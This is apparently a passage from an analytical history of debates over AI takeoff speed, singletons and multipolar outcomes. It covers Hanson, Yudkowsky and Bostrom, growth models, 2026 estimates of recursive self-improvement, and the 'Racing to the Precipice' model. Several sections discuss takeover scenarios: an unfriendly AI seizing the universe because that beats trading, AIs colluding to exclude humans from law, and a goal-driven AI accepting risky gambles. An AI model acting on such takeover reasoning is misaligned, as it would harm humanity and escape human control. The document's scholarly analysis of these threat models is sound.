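Hanson started from estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth described them well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy as a whole doesn't yet grow that fast because, in his model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.

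The move to farming multiplied the economy's growth rate by about 246, and the move to industry multiplied it by about 144. Another step of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Sandberg reports that each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double once. If the current era lasts about as many doublings as the earlier ones, the next transition would come during the 21st century. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines able to replace human workers, probably brain emulations.

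He had reached a similar result in 1998 by a different method. Using a standard growth model, he assumed that computers at first help workers and later, as their price falls, replace them. Factories can build new machines much faster than people can grow up, which takes two decades. In the model, the economy's growth rate rose at least tenfold, so that output doubled in months, and the change from a human economy to a machine economy took a few years. Sandberg noted that the model left out the effect of faster growth on technological progress, which would have made the change quicker.

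Hanson therefore accepted that growth could be very fast, since an economy that doubles every two weeks would grow far faster than any in recorded history. But he doubted that one project could grow that fast while the rest of the world barely changed.

Hanson's evidence is weak in that it covers only two changes of era, or three if the evolution of the brain counts as one, and estimates of output in prehistory are very rough. Bostrom described the figures at the start of his book but gave them little weight, because he thought there were stronger reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously.

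### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed at the outset that human-level AI would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

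Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea years before almost anyone else, and his skilled staff used their own tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even a look at modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool sounded absurd, a small team of AI minds should be any different.

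Yudkowsky replied that farming set too low a standard, and that an innovation would have to be on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He counted only two successful takeovers of the world, by the first molecule that could copy itself and by the human brain, and excluded farming and industry.

Hanson accepted that some innovations had let one competitor eliminate the rest, citing the apparent single origin of all life on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. He said the gap between the best competitor and the others is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when firms buy from one another, follow shared standards or can copy what they see.

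Yudkowsky agreed with everything on this list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would gain a larger lead than human teams with good tools.

Much of the later debate returned to this exchange. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested on many kinds of innovation. Yudkowsky objected that past cases are a good guide only when the new case resembles them, and that no past case involved a mind redesigning itself. In December he said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. By then they had written dozens of posts, and neither had changed his position much. Hanson's final complaint was that Yudkowsky's argument relied on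 untested concepts, so outsiders had little reason to trust it. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the concepts are wrong. Engelbart's failure does not settle the question either, because his tools did not do the thinking themselves.

### Jane Street and the returns on thinking

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the pioneers of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had controlled of theirs, and Hanson opposed it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

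In a summary written after the original posts, Hanson wrote that the key issue was the size of the undiscovered insights about thinking in general. If a few are very powerful, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. If ability comes mostly from detailed knowledge about particular subjects, one insight gives no such lead. Yudkowsky believed there were such powerful insights, while Hanson believed that detailed knowledge mattered more.

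In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a MIRI technical report, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out what evidence could settle this. He took up a remark in Sandberg's survey that many people had written formulas for a sharp speed-up in economic or technological growth, but hardly anyone had tried to formalise Good's argument. Yudkowsky thought the central quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

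He looked for this quantity in several places, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He developed the evolutionary argument furthest. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection keeps enlarging brains only while the benefits of extra intelligence outweigh these drawbacks. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over a few million years, which suggests that the returns had not fallen away. The evidence from chess is less encouraging, because each similar gain in the programs' ratings required another doubling of computing power.

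Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved his position. He listed many open questions and proposed that each side draw its curve of returns and specify which historical observations would refute it. This was an advance on his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which each had mostly argued that the other was using the wrong comparisons.

### Bostrom's formula

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defined the start and end of a takeoff. A takeoff starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology of 2014, and ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. Bostrom distinguished three classes of takeoff by how long this takes.

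| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Adapt existing systems to the problem, but not develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared in advance |

Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" fits awkwardly into this table, which has no row for weeks. Hanson's transition of a few years would count as moderate.

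Bostrom admitted that a moderate or fast takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion. The agricultural revolution took centuries or millennia, and the industrial revolution took decades or centuries. He nevertheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, and explained why with this formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence rises quickly if people apply a lot of skilled effort or if the system is easy to improve.

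Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing insight might be delaying an otherwise complete system. A program might also gain knowledge very quickly. If it read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, it could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks and would then know far more than any person. Adding hardware might be even easier. If the first human-level program runs on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power, and specially designed chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom called a stock of unused resources like this an overhang.

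He also borrowed from Yudkowsky the idea that people misjudge progress below human level. An AI seems merely stupid as it slowly passes the mouse and the chimpanzee, and then it crosses the small gap between a dull person and Einstein in perhaps a month. Sandberg had already put this idea into a simple model, in which human intelligence stays the same and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. The machine's progress surprises people only because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

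Optimization power, the effort that goes into improving an AI system, comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. Bostrom expected people to work harder and spend more once a system looked promising. Later the system might reach the "crossover", when it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, any gain in ability also increases the effort that produces the next gain.

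Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, but did not say which of those two was more likely. He thought a slow takeoff would be more plausible if the first human-level AI came from a large project already using expensive supercomputers, because nobody could then cheaply give it a thousand times more hardware.

### The formula with numbers

Suppose that recalcitrance is a constant, k, and that the AI does all the work of improving itself, using all its intelligence. Then optimization power, O, equals intelligence, I, so dI/dt = I/k. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, as I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the intelligence at the start. The doubling time is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. If k is 26 months, intelligence doubles about every 18 months.

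Bostrom's other case starts before the AI can help much. People apply a constant effort c, and the system doubles every 18 months, which is roughly what Moore's law and better software had achieved together. For a constant effort to produce ever larger gains, recalcitrance has to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom set it at 1/I, which gives dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals c, and from then on the total effort is c + I:

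dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Solving this gives a time of (18 ÷ ln 2) × ln(2n ÷ (n + 1)) months to reach n times the crossover level. The table compares the two cases, each starting when the AI takes over the work.

| Intelligence compared with the start | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 10 years | 17.7 months |
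| 1,000 times | 15 years | Just under 18 months |
| Infinite | Never | 18 months |

In the right-hand column, intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Bostrom didn't believe this would literally happen, because physical limits would raise recalcitrance first. In this scenario, though, almost all of the growth comes at the end. The AI's capability would double in the first seven and a half months, and ten months later it would be a thousand times what it was at the start.

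Sandberg's survey had a more general version of this equation, which applies to any quantity X that feeds its own growth:

dX/dt = gX^φ

The exponent φ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level already reached, and g sets the pace. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is above 1, the level reaches infinity in a finite time. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to φ = 1, while Bostrom's falling recalcitrance approaches φ = 2 once the AI does nearly all the work. If recalcitrance instead rose in proportion to intelligence, φ would be 0, and the AI would improve by the same amount every year.

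Small differences in φ greatly change how fast X grows. If X starts at 1 and g is 1 per year, after ten years X is 36 if φ is 0.5 and about 22,000 if φ is 1. If φ is 1.1, X is infinite by then. No measurement of past progress in any technology is precise enough to distinguish exponents of 1 and 1.1 with confidence, which is one reason reasonable people could disagree so widely about takeoff speed.

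### What each would dispute

Hanson would have questioned the crossover. In his review of *Superintelligence*, he again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Most of what a firm uses comes from other firms, and an AI project's own contribution starts out tiny by comparison. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's reading group considered Google, whose staff use its search engine in their own work. If they spend 0.5% of their time searching and Google makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, so the feedback loop exists but would take a very long time to matter.

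The group's summary broke Bostrom's argument into ten steps, and the summary's writer did not think the argument held. The weakest step was the claim that fast progress before the crossover would either become explosive or bring the crossover close. Readers added that optimization power often increases in promising fields without any single project coming to rival the rest of the world. The post also compared public spending on renewable energy since the 1970s with the technology's progress. Spending rose steeply around 1980, while several measures of progress continued in nearly straight lines.

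One reader noticed that most of Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance in algorithms instead showed how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. Another asked why a project would have left easy improvements unused, since an AI that could read quickly would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level.

Yudkowsky had less to object to, since Bostrom had taken the idea of recursive self-improvement largely from him. But Bostrom's formula leaves recalcitrance unknown, and Yudkowsky's report from a year earlier was about how to estimate it from evidence. Yudkowsky also thought a gradual takeoff would happen only in a narrow range of conditions between failure and explosion, whereas Bostrom treated moderate takeoffs as a serious possibility. Bostrom's two cases partly support Yudkowsky's view, because growth is exponential only when the exponent φ is exactly 1. But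 a φ slightly below 1 can produce decades of almost exponential growth, so a slow takeoff does not require φ to be exactly 1.

Sandberg would have accepted the equations and warned against reading them literally. He thought some economists were mistaken to choose formulas that exclude a finite-time singularity because infinite knowledge is impossible. Equations for gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these as a sign that the equations stop applying there. Similarly, a growth model might be accurate until shortly before its singularity, when some factor it omits takes over. He judged models by how well they fitted the past and present.

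### Where the split ran

Yudkowsky's strongest opponent on a fast local takeoff, Robin Hanson, was affiliated with FHI, and Yudkowsky's most influential ally, Nick Bostrom, was its director. The disagreement therefore did not divide the two institutes, though it was internal to FHI only in a loose sense because Hanson was an associate.

Sandberg, who worked at FHI full time, fell between Hanson and Bostrom. He found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely fast if people could copy minds as they copy software. He took no position on whether one project would pull ahead. In one model he surveyed, by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the speed depends heavily on spending. Solomonoff supposed that machines join the community of computer scientists, which then doubles computing power per dollar more quickly. If annual spending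 initially buys machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches its singularity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, argued in one of his two guest posts during the 2008 debate that emulations could also lead to a fast local takeoff. In a 2010 paper, he and Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if AI had to wait for better software while hardware kept improving, the delay would make the takeoff more abrupt, because cheap computers would be ready to run the software in large numbers once it arrived. Their paper supported the idea of a hardware overhang, which Bostrom used four years later. Doubts also came from MIRI's side, through Grace, who ran her reading group on MIRI's behalf.

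The institutes differed in how they expressed themselves. Bostrom, FHI's director, wrote "likely" and kept the slow case open, while Yudkowsky wrote as though anyone who understood self-improvement should expect an intelligence explosion. But on the central question of whether self-improvement could carry one machine past humanity in a short time, Bostrom was much closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson. If it could, whoever controlled that machine might end up ruling everyone else.

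### The evidence in 2026

In 2008 AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, so nobody could measure its contribution. By 2026 researchers could at least try. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power.

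Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements. Each loop's strength is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when algorithms get 1% better. Progress accelerates without outside help if the two strengths add up to more than 1, and gradually dies out if they add up to less. The two strengths are Sandberg's exponent split into parts that researchers can try to measure.

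Bostrom's examples both assume that the AI's design effort equals its intelligence, which sets the second loop to 1. The first loop is 0 when recalcitrance is constant and 1 when it falls as 1/I, so the totals are 1 and 2, and growth could not fizzle out in either example. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that the first loop is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. But Bostrom's 18-month doubling assumed a roughly constant effort.

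Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the total gain per point had been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software by themselves. There were signs that this figure was rising.

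Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration soon after it began. Suppose an AI system needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount of computation at first, a thousandfold reduction in one only about halves the total. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

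Reports from inside the laboratories sound more dramatic. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the release of a preview of its coding agent. But writing code is only one part of research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats an AI that can fully build its successor as a future possibility.

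METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, based an experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported in 2026 that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people.

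Bostrom's argument about a knowledge overhang has held up badly. Developers trained large language models on much of the internet long before anyone called them human-level, as the reader in Grace's group had expected, so little of the overhang was left. They also used enormous, expensive computer clusters, which was Bostrom's own condition for a slower takeoff. Several companies improved their models side by side over years, which looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and the estimates for 2026 suggest that this had not yet happened.

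Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

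## One dominant power or many

A fast takeoff could leave one machine, or the people who control it, with no equal. A slower or more widely shared takeoff could leave many powerful machines, firms and governments competing. Yudkowsky expected a single winner and thought the main task was to make sure the winner was Friendly. Hanson thought a single winner unlikely and worried about the effects of planning for one. Bostrom's view was close to Yudkowsky's, but he devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to a world with many powers.

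### What a singleton is

In an email of November 1998, Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" for a world with one power at the top, though he admitted that he still lacked a good definition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also controls the major features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land.

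A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could be one if everybody followed it and enforced it on others, and if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. People living under a singleton could still pursue different aims, as citizens of a democracy do. A machine singleton might only guarantee security and otherwise go unnoticed. But a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

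Bostrom thought a good singleton would be valuable because any singleton can solve global coordination problems. It could prevent arms races and stop rival colonists from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them, as Hanson's 1998 model predicted they would.

The drawback of a singleton is that nothing outside it can correct it if it governs badly. In a world of many countries, if one ruins its economy, people can emigrate, neighbours can overtake or invade it, and its citizens can see a better example abroad.

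Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence for the last step, to a singleton, since states have often grown by competing with other states and a singleton would have no competitors. He also gave no date, and a slow federation of governments would fulfil his prediction just as a machine seizing power would.

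### From a lead to lasting control

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The route from an early lead to lasting control has four steps:

1. One project starts its takeoff before its rivals.
2. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage before they catch up.
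3. It uses the advantage to suppress them and forms a singleton.
4. The singleton prevents any new challenger from arising.

Bostrom thought that a lead of months might be enough for the second step. This depends on how fast the takeoff is. If it takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started, but if it takes decades, several projects will be under way at once.

The pattern of growth also matters, as Bostrom's two worked examples of a takeoff show. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If recalcitrance stays constant, the leader has a modest advantage, always about 26% ahead. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, the advantage becomes overwhelming, because the follower has reached less than four times its starting level when the leader reaches a thousand times.

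Both calculations assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Leaked ideas would narrow the gap, as Hanson had argued. Rivals could also notice the project and attack it, or a government could take it over. Shulman doubted in 2008 that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would let a private firm keep such a lead.

The third step fails if whoever holds the advantage decides not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. It might have failed if it had tried, because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and territory.

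Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that an AI might be less cautious than people or states. People rarely bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, and a state will hardly ever risk all its land to gain a tenth more. The American and Soviet governments left each other's territory alone because each feared losing its own. An AI's attitude to risk would depend largely on its goals. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible values the second trillion as highly as the first, so it may accept a gamble that a person would refuse. A machine that wants only a fixed number would have less reason to take the risk.

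Bostrom thought that future surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton last for ever. Better cryptography could instead make some centralised kinds of singleton harder to form.

### Yudkowsky's single winner

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tended to give one group or machine the option of becoming a singleton. In their book, Hanson and Yudkowsky include his description of three possible situations:

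- Nobody can dominate, even if inventors keep their discoveries to themselves.
- One competitor would pull ahead if nobody shared discoveries, but sharing prevents this.
- Even with sharing, one further discovery gives a competitor the option of taking over the world.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, building machines from individual molecules, probably belonged in the second group and AI in the third. If he was right about AI, agreements to share research would not be enough, because the goals of the first AI to improve itself successfully would decide what happened to everyone else.

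In his example, an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead might gain 10 units of value by trading with people and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it would take over. He made up the numbers, but the argument holds as long as the second is larger and the AI expects to succeed. Hanson disputed the last condition.

Yudkowsky thought a single project would end up in control even if takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but had been done before.

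Besides thinking that a singleton was likely, Yudkowsky thought that a world without one would be terrible. Many agents with the power to attack one another would waste resources on defence and compete to seize more, and nobody could stop a sadist with a powerful computer from torturing enormous numbers of captive minds. If AI improved too slowly to take over, he wanted emulations to set up a singleton or something close to it, in the form of a constitutional system that a majority would control. He linked to Bostrom's note when he made this argument, and his reasons were largely the same.

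### "Not Taking Over the World"

Hanson accused Yudkowsky of wanting a few brilliant programmers to build "a God to rule us all" that would love whatever they told it to love. Yudkowsky objected that he had repeatedly said programmers should not give a Friendly AI their own values. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humanity would want on careful reflection and act on whatever people's wishes had in common.

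Yudkowsky developed his reply in "Not Taking Over the World", a post of 15 December 2008. He asked Hanson to imagine that somebody had given him unlimited power and to say how he would use it without taking over the world. Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave people sick and poor. He accepted that refusing to act would be right for someone who did not trust himself not to destroy the world, but he did not think it was the best use of the power.

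Unlimited power also removes the usual excuses for ruling badly, because its holder does not need to crush enemies or spy on people in case they rebel. Hanson also could not argue that any AI would have its own interests and would simply trade with humanity, because Yudkowsky supposed that the programmers could make a machine with no experiences and no interest in itself that would serve only the ends they chose.

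The thought experiment supports only the conclusion that if a project is certain to have such power, its members can't avoid responsibility by refusing to plan. It does not show that anyone will have that power, and Yudkowsky assumed a fast takeoff and designers who could specify the AI's goals exactly.

Hanson replied that he would take the power if he expected somebody worse to take it otherwise. He would then think very carefully and look for good advisers. He approved of Yudkowsky's work on the problem, but objected that people who overestimated the chance of a single winner would give too little attention to other important possibilities. He made the same complaint about global warming, which he considered real and serious.

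### The danger of planning for one winner

Hanson made a stronger objection in his post "Total Tech Wars". He argued that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. If each side believes that the other wants total victory, each will refuse to share or trade and will devote everything to winning, so the belief itself creates a total war. He thought emulations would bring the largest disruption he could foresee, but saw nothing in the technology that required a war. He thought it would be far better if the firms that made them sought profits and came to depend on one another.

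Yudkowsky found the phrase "total war" inflammatory. He said that whether a technology was winner-take-all depended on what people could invent, even if nobody fought or wanted to win, and that writing a computer program was hardly an attack on anyone. Hanson answered that announcing a plan for an AI to take over the world would sound like a declaration of war to everyone else, however kind the AI's goals were. He added that if AIs could not take over easily, the announcement could needlessly cause a serious conflict.

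Each man had identified a real risk. Hanson's argument works best in Yudkowsky's second situation, where sharing prevents domination but breaks down if the sides distrust each other. In the third, one side's restraint would only let another side win. Yudkowsky agreed that self-fulfilling prophecies were possible only in the second, so the dispute again depended on what kind of technology AI was. Hanson conceded that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if someone convinced him of Yudkowsky's assumptions.

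They also disagreed about whether people would be safe among many AIs. Hanson expected future beings to respect some property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would allow old-fashioned humans to live on a tiny share of an enormous income. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of the legal system, because they could inspect one another's code and watch all their investments at once, and so would need less of the trust that holds human societies together. Hanson thought economists already understood how selfish creatures cooperate, and that policing them would cost only somewhat more.

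The weak point in Hanson's answer is that his agents would keep the rules because they need one another, and they might not need humans. But Yudkowsky did not show that the AIs could exclude humans without putting their own property at risk.

### Many powers in *Superintelligence*

In chapter 11, Bostrom considered what he called a multipolar outcome, in which many powers compete after advanced AI arrives and none dominates. It might come about by itself, or people might choose it because they thought it safer than trusting one machine. The chapter is largely about why it might be a bad choice.

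The first problem is that wages might fall below what a person needs to live. Bostrom assumed that machines able to do human work cheaply arrived quickly, and that governments regulated little and protected property strongly. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for Katja Grace's reading group, summarises his conclusion that human workers would then earn about what it cost to replace them with machines.

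Bostrom compared people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because tractors and cars had made most of them too expensive to feed. In a passage reprinted by the blog Afflictor, he suggested that people might keep work only where customers preferred a human, just as some buyers now pay more for handmade goods. His examples included athletes, artists, lovers and leaders.

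Unlike horses, people can own capital. Bostrom put capital's share of world income at about 30%, with the rest going to workers. If output grew tenfold and nearly all of it went to the owners of capital, their income would be about 33 times as high. Even a small shareholder could become rich, but people with no capital would depend on charity or the state.

This wealth might not last, because populations can grow until each person again has only enough to survive. For humans that would take generations, but a firm could copy a digital worker as quickly as it copies a file. Firms would profit from making more copies until an extra worker earned only the cost of its hardware and electricity. The economy might then be immense while almost everyone lived at subsistence level.

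Bostrom thought that copying digital workers would change more than their pay. An employer could save a worker in a rested and eager state, run a copy for a few hours and then delete it. Competition would favour minds that did the most work for the least money, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. It might even favour software with no experiences at all. Bostrom called a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit "a Disneyland without children".

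Governments could interrupt this process at several points by taxing capital, limiting copying or slowing the introduction of machines. Bostrom assumes little regulation, which excludes all three, so the chapter describes the effects of unrestrained competition. If many powers could agree on those limits and enforce them worldwide, they would have gone some way towards forming a singleton.

Bostrom described several ways a singleton might still form later. In an economy of emulations, a project might build a better kind of AI, starting a second transition, and gain the decisive advantage that nobody had gained in the first. Groups of copies of one mind might also outcompete ordinary organisations, because copies with the same goals would have little need to watch one another and might sacrifice themselves for the group. Finally, the powers might unite by treaty. All would benefit from avoiding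 war, but each would want proof that the others would keep their promises. Machines built to enforce the treaty might provide that proof, though the parties would have to trust the machines.

### What the Singularity Institute wrote

Before it was renamed in 2013, the Singularity Institute published nothing of its own on multipolar outcomes as long as chapter 11, which is about 25 pages. Shulman's papers came closest. According to Timelines, his 2009 conference paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", has about 1,800 words. "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms", from 2010, is about twice as long.

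The second paper contained much of what Bostrom later used. Shulman argued that emulations could outnumber humans, do nearly any task more cheaply and push most wages below what a human needs to live. He cited Hanson for the economics. He then argued that evolution among copies would favour groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. These groups might override human values, but they might also make worldwide coordination easier.

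So the institute had covered the subject, though briefly. MIRI's book of the debate contains far more on competition between many powers, but much of that came from Hanson, who was arguing against Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer. Yudkowsky's posts mostly treat a world without a singleton as a reason to want one, and he did not ask in any detail how people would earn a living in such a world.

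### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied many powers at an earlier stage, when several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. They wanted to know when competition would lead teams to neglect safety. Their model has five parts:

- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets at some value between 0 and µ.
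- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

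A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In an example with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, team A happens to have a capability of 1.6 and team B a capability of 1.2. The outcome depends on who knows these capabilities.

If A and B each know both figures, A has to consider that B could score 1.2 by taking no precautions. To match that score, A can have a safety level of at most 0.4. A then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

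If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6, so their scores are also 0.8 and 0.6. A wins again, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by a small amount x would raise a team's chance of winning by x/2, but it would also add x to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. A therefore wins by 0.6 to 0.2 with no risk of disaster.

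The same team wins in all three cases, and information affects only the precautions it takes. The chance of disaster, averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, is 0% with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. The next table applies the model's formulas to other cases.

| Teams | Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
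|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk falls when skill matters more and when teams dislike each other less. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own strength and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. It is usually highest when they know everyone's, but when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know only their own strength take more risks.

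Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and merging them where possible. They were less hopeful about controlling information, but suggested that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. In a later paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom warned that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could intensify competition, while openness about safety measures looked beneficial.

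The model is too simple for its numbers to serve as forecasts. It assumes that each team chooses its precautions once, that every team feels the same enmity, and that any extra safety slows a team down. Real teams can share safety methods that barely slow them down, and they can misjudge how safe they are. The result that ignorance helps also depends on teams responding to it calmly. A team that feared it was behind, even without evidence, might cut corners anyway.

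The paper, on competing AI projects, came out in October 2013 as an FHI technical report. Armstrong and Bostrom worked at FHI, but Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). He had been writing about AI and arms control since 2009. MIRI later added that the journal *AI & Society* had published the paper in July 2015.

### Probability or only attention

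Hanson, an FHI research associate, thought a world of many powers much more likely than Yudkowsky did. It is unclear whether Bostrom also thought so. In 2005 he already thought a singleton would probably form eventually. In 2014 he judged slow takeoffs, which most favour several powers, less likely than moderate or fast ones. He gave no probability for a multipolar outcome, and he ended his chapter on the subject by explaining how a singleton might follow one.

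"Racing to the Precipice" models many teams competing to build the first AI, but it assumes that this AI will be extremely powerful, and the outcome depends only on the team that wins. This matches Yudkowsky's view that the first AI would dominate, except that several teams could build it. The paper is therefore not evidence that FHI expected many powers to survive.

Bostrom may still have thought a world with many powers somewhat more likely than Yudkowsky did, because he took moderate takeoffs more seriously, but neither man published numbers that would allow a comparison. Their texts do show that Bostrom worked out what many powers would do to wages, populations and safety, while Yudkowsky focused almost entirely on the goals of the machine he expected to become dominant.

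## Whether brain emulations would or should come first

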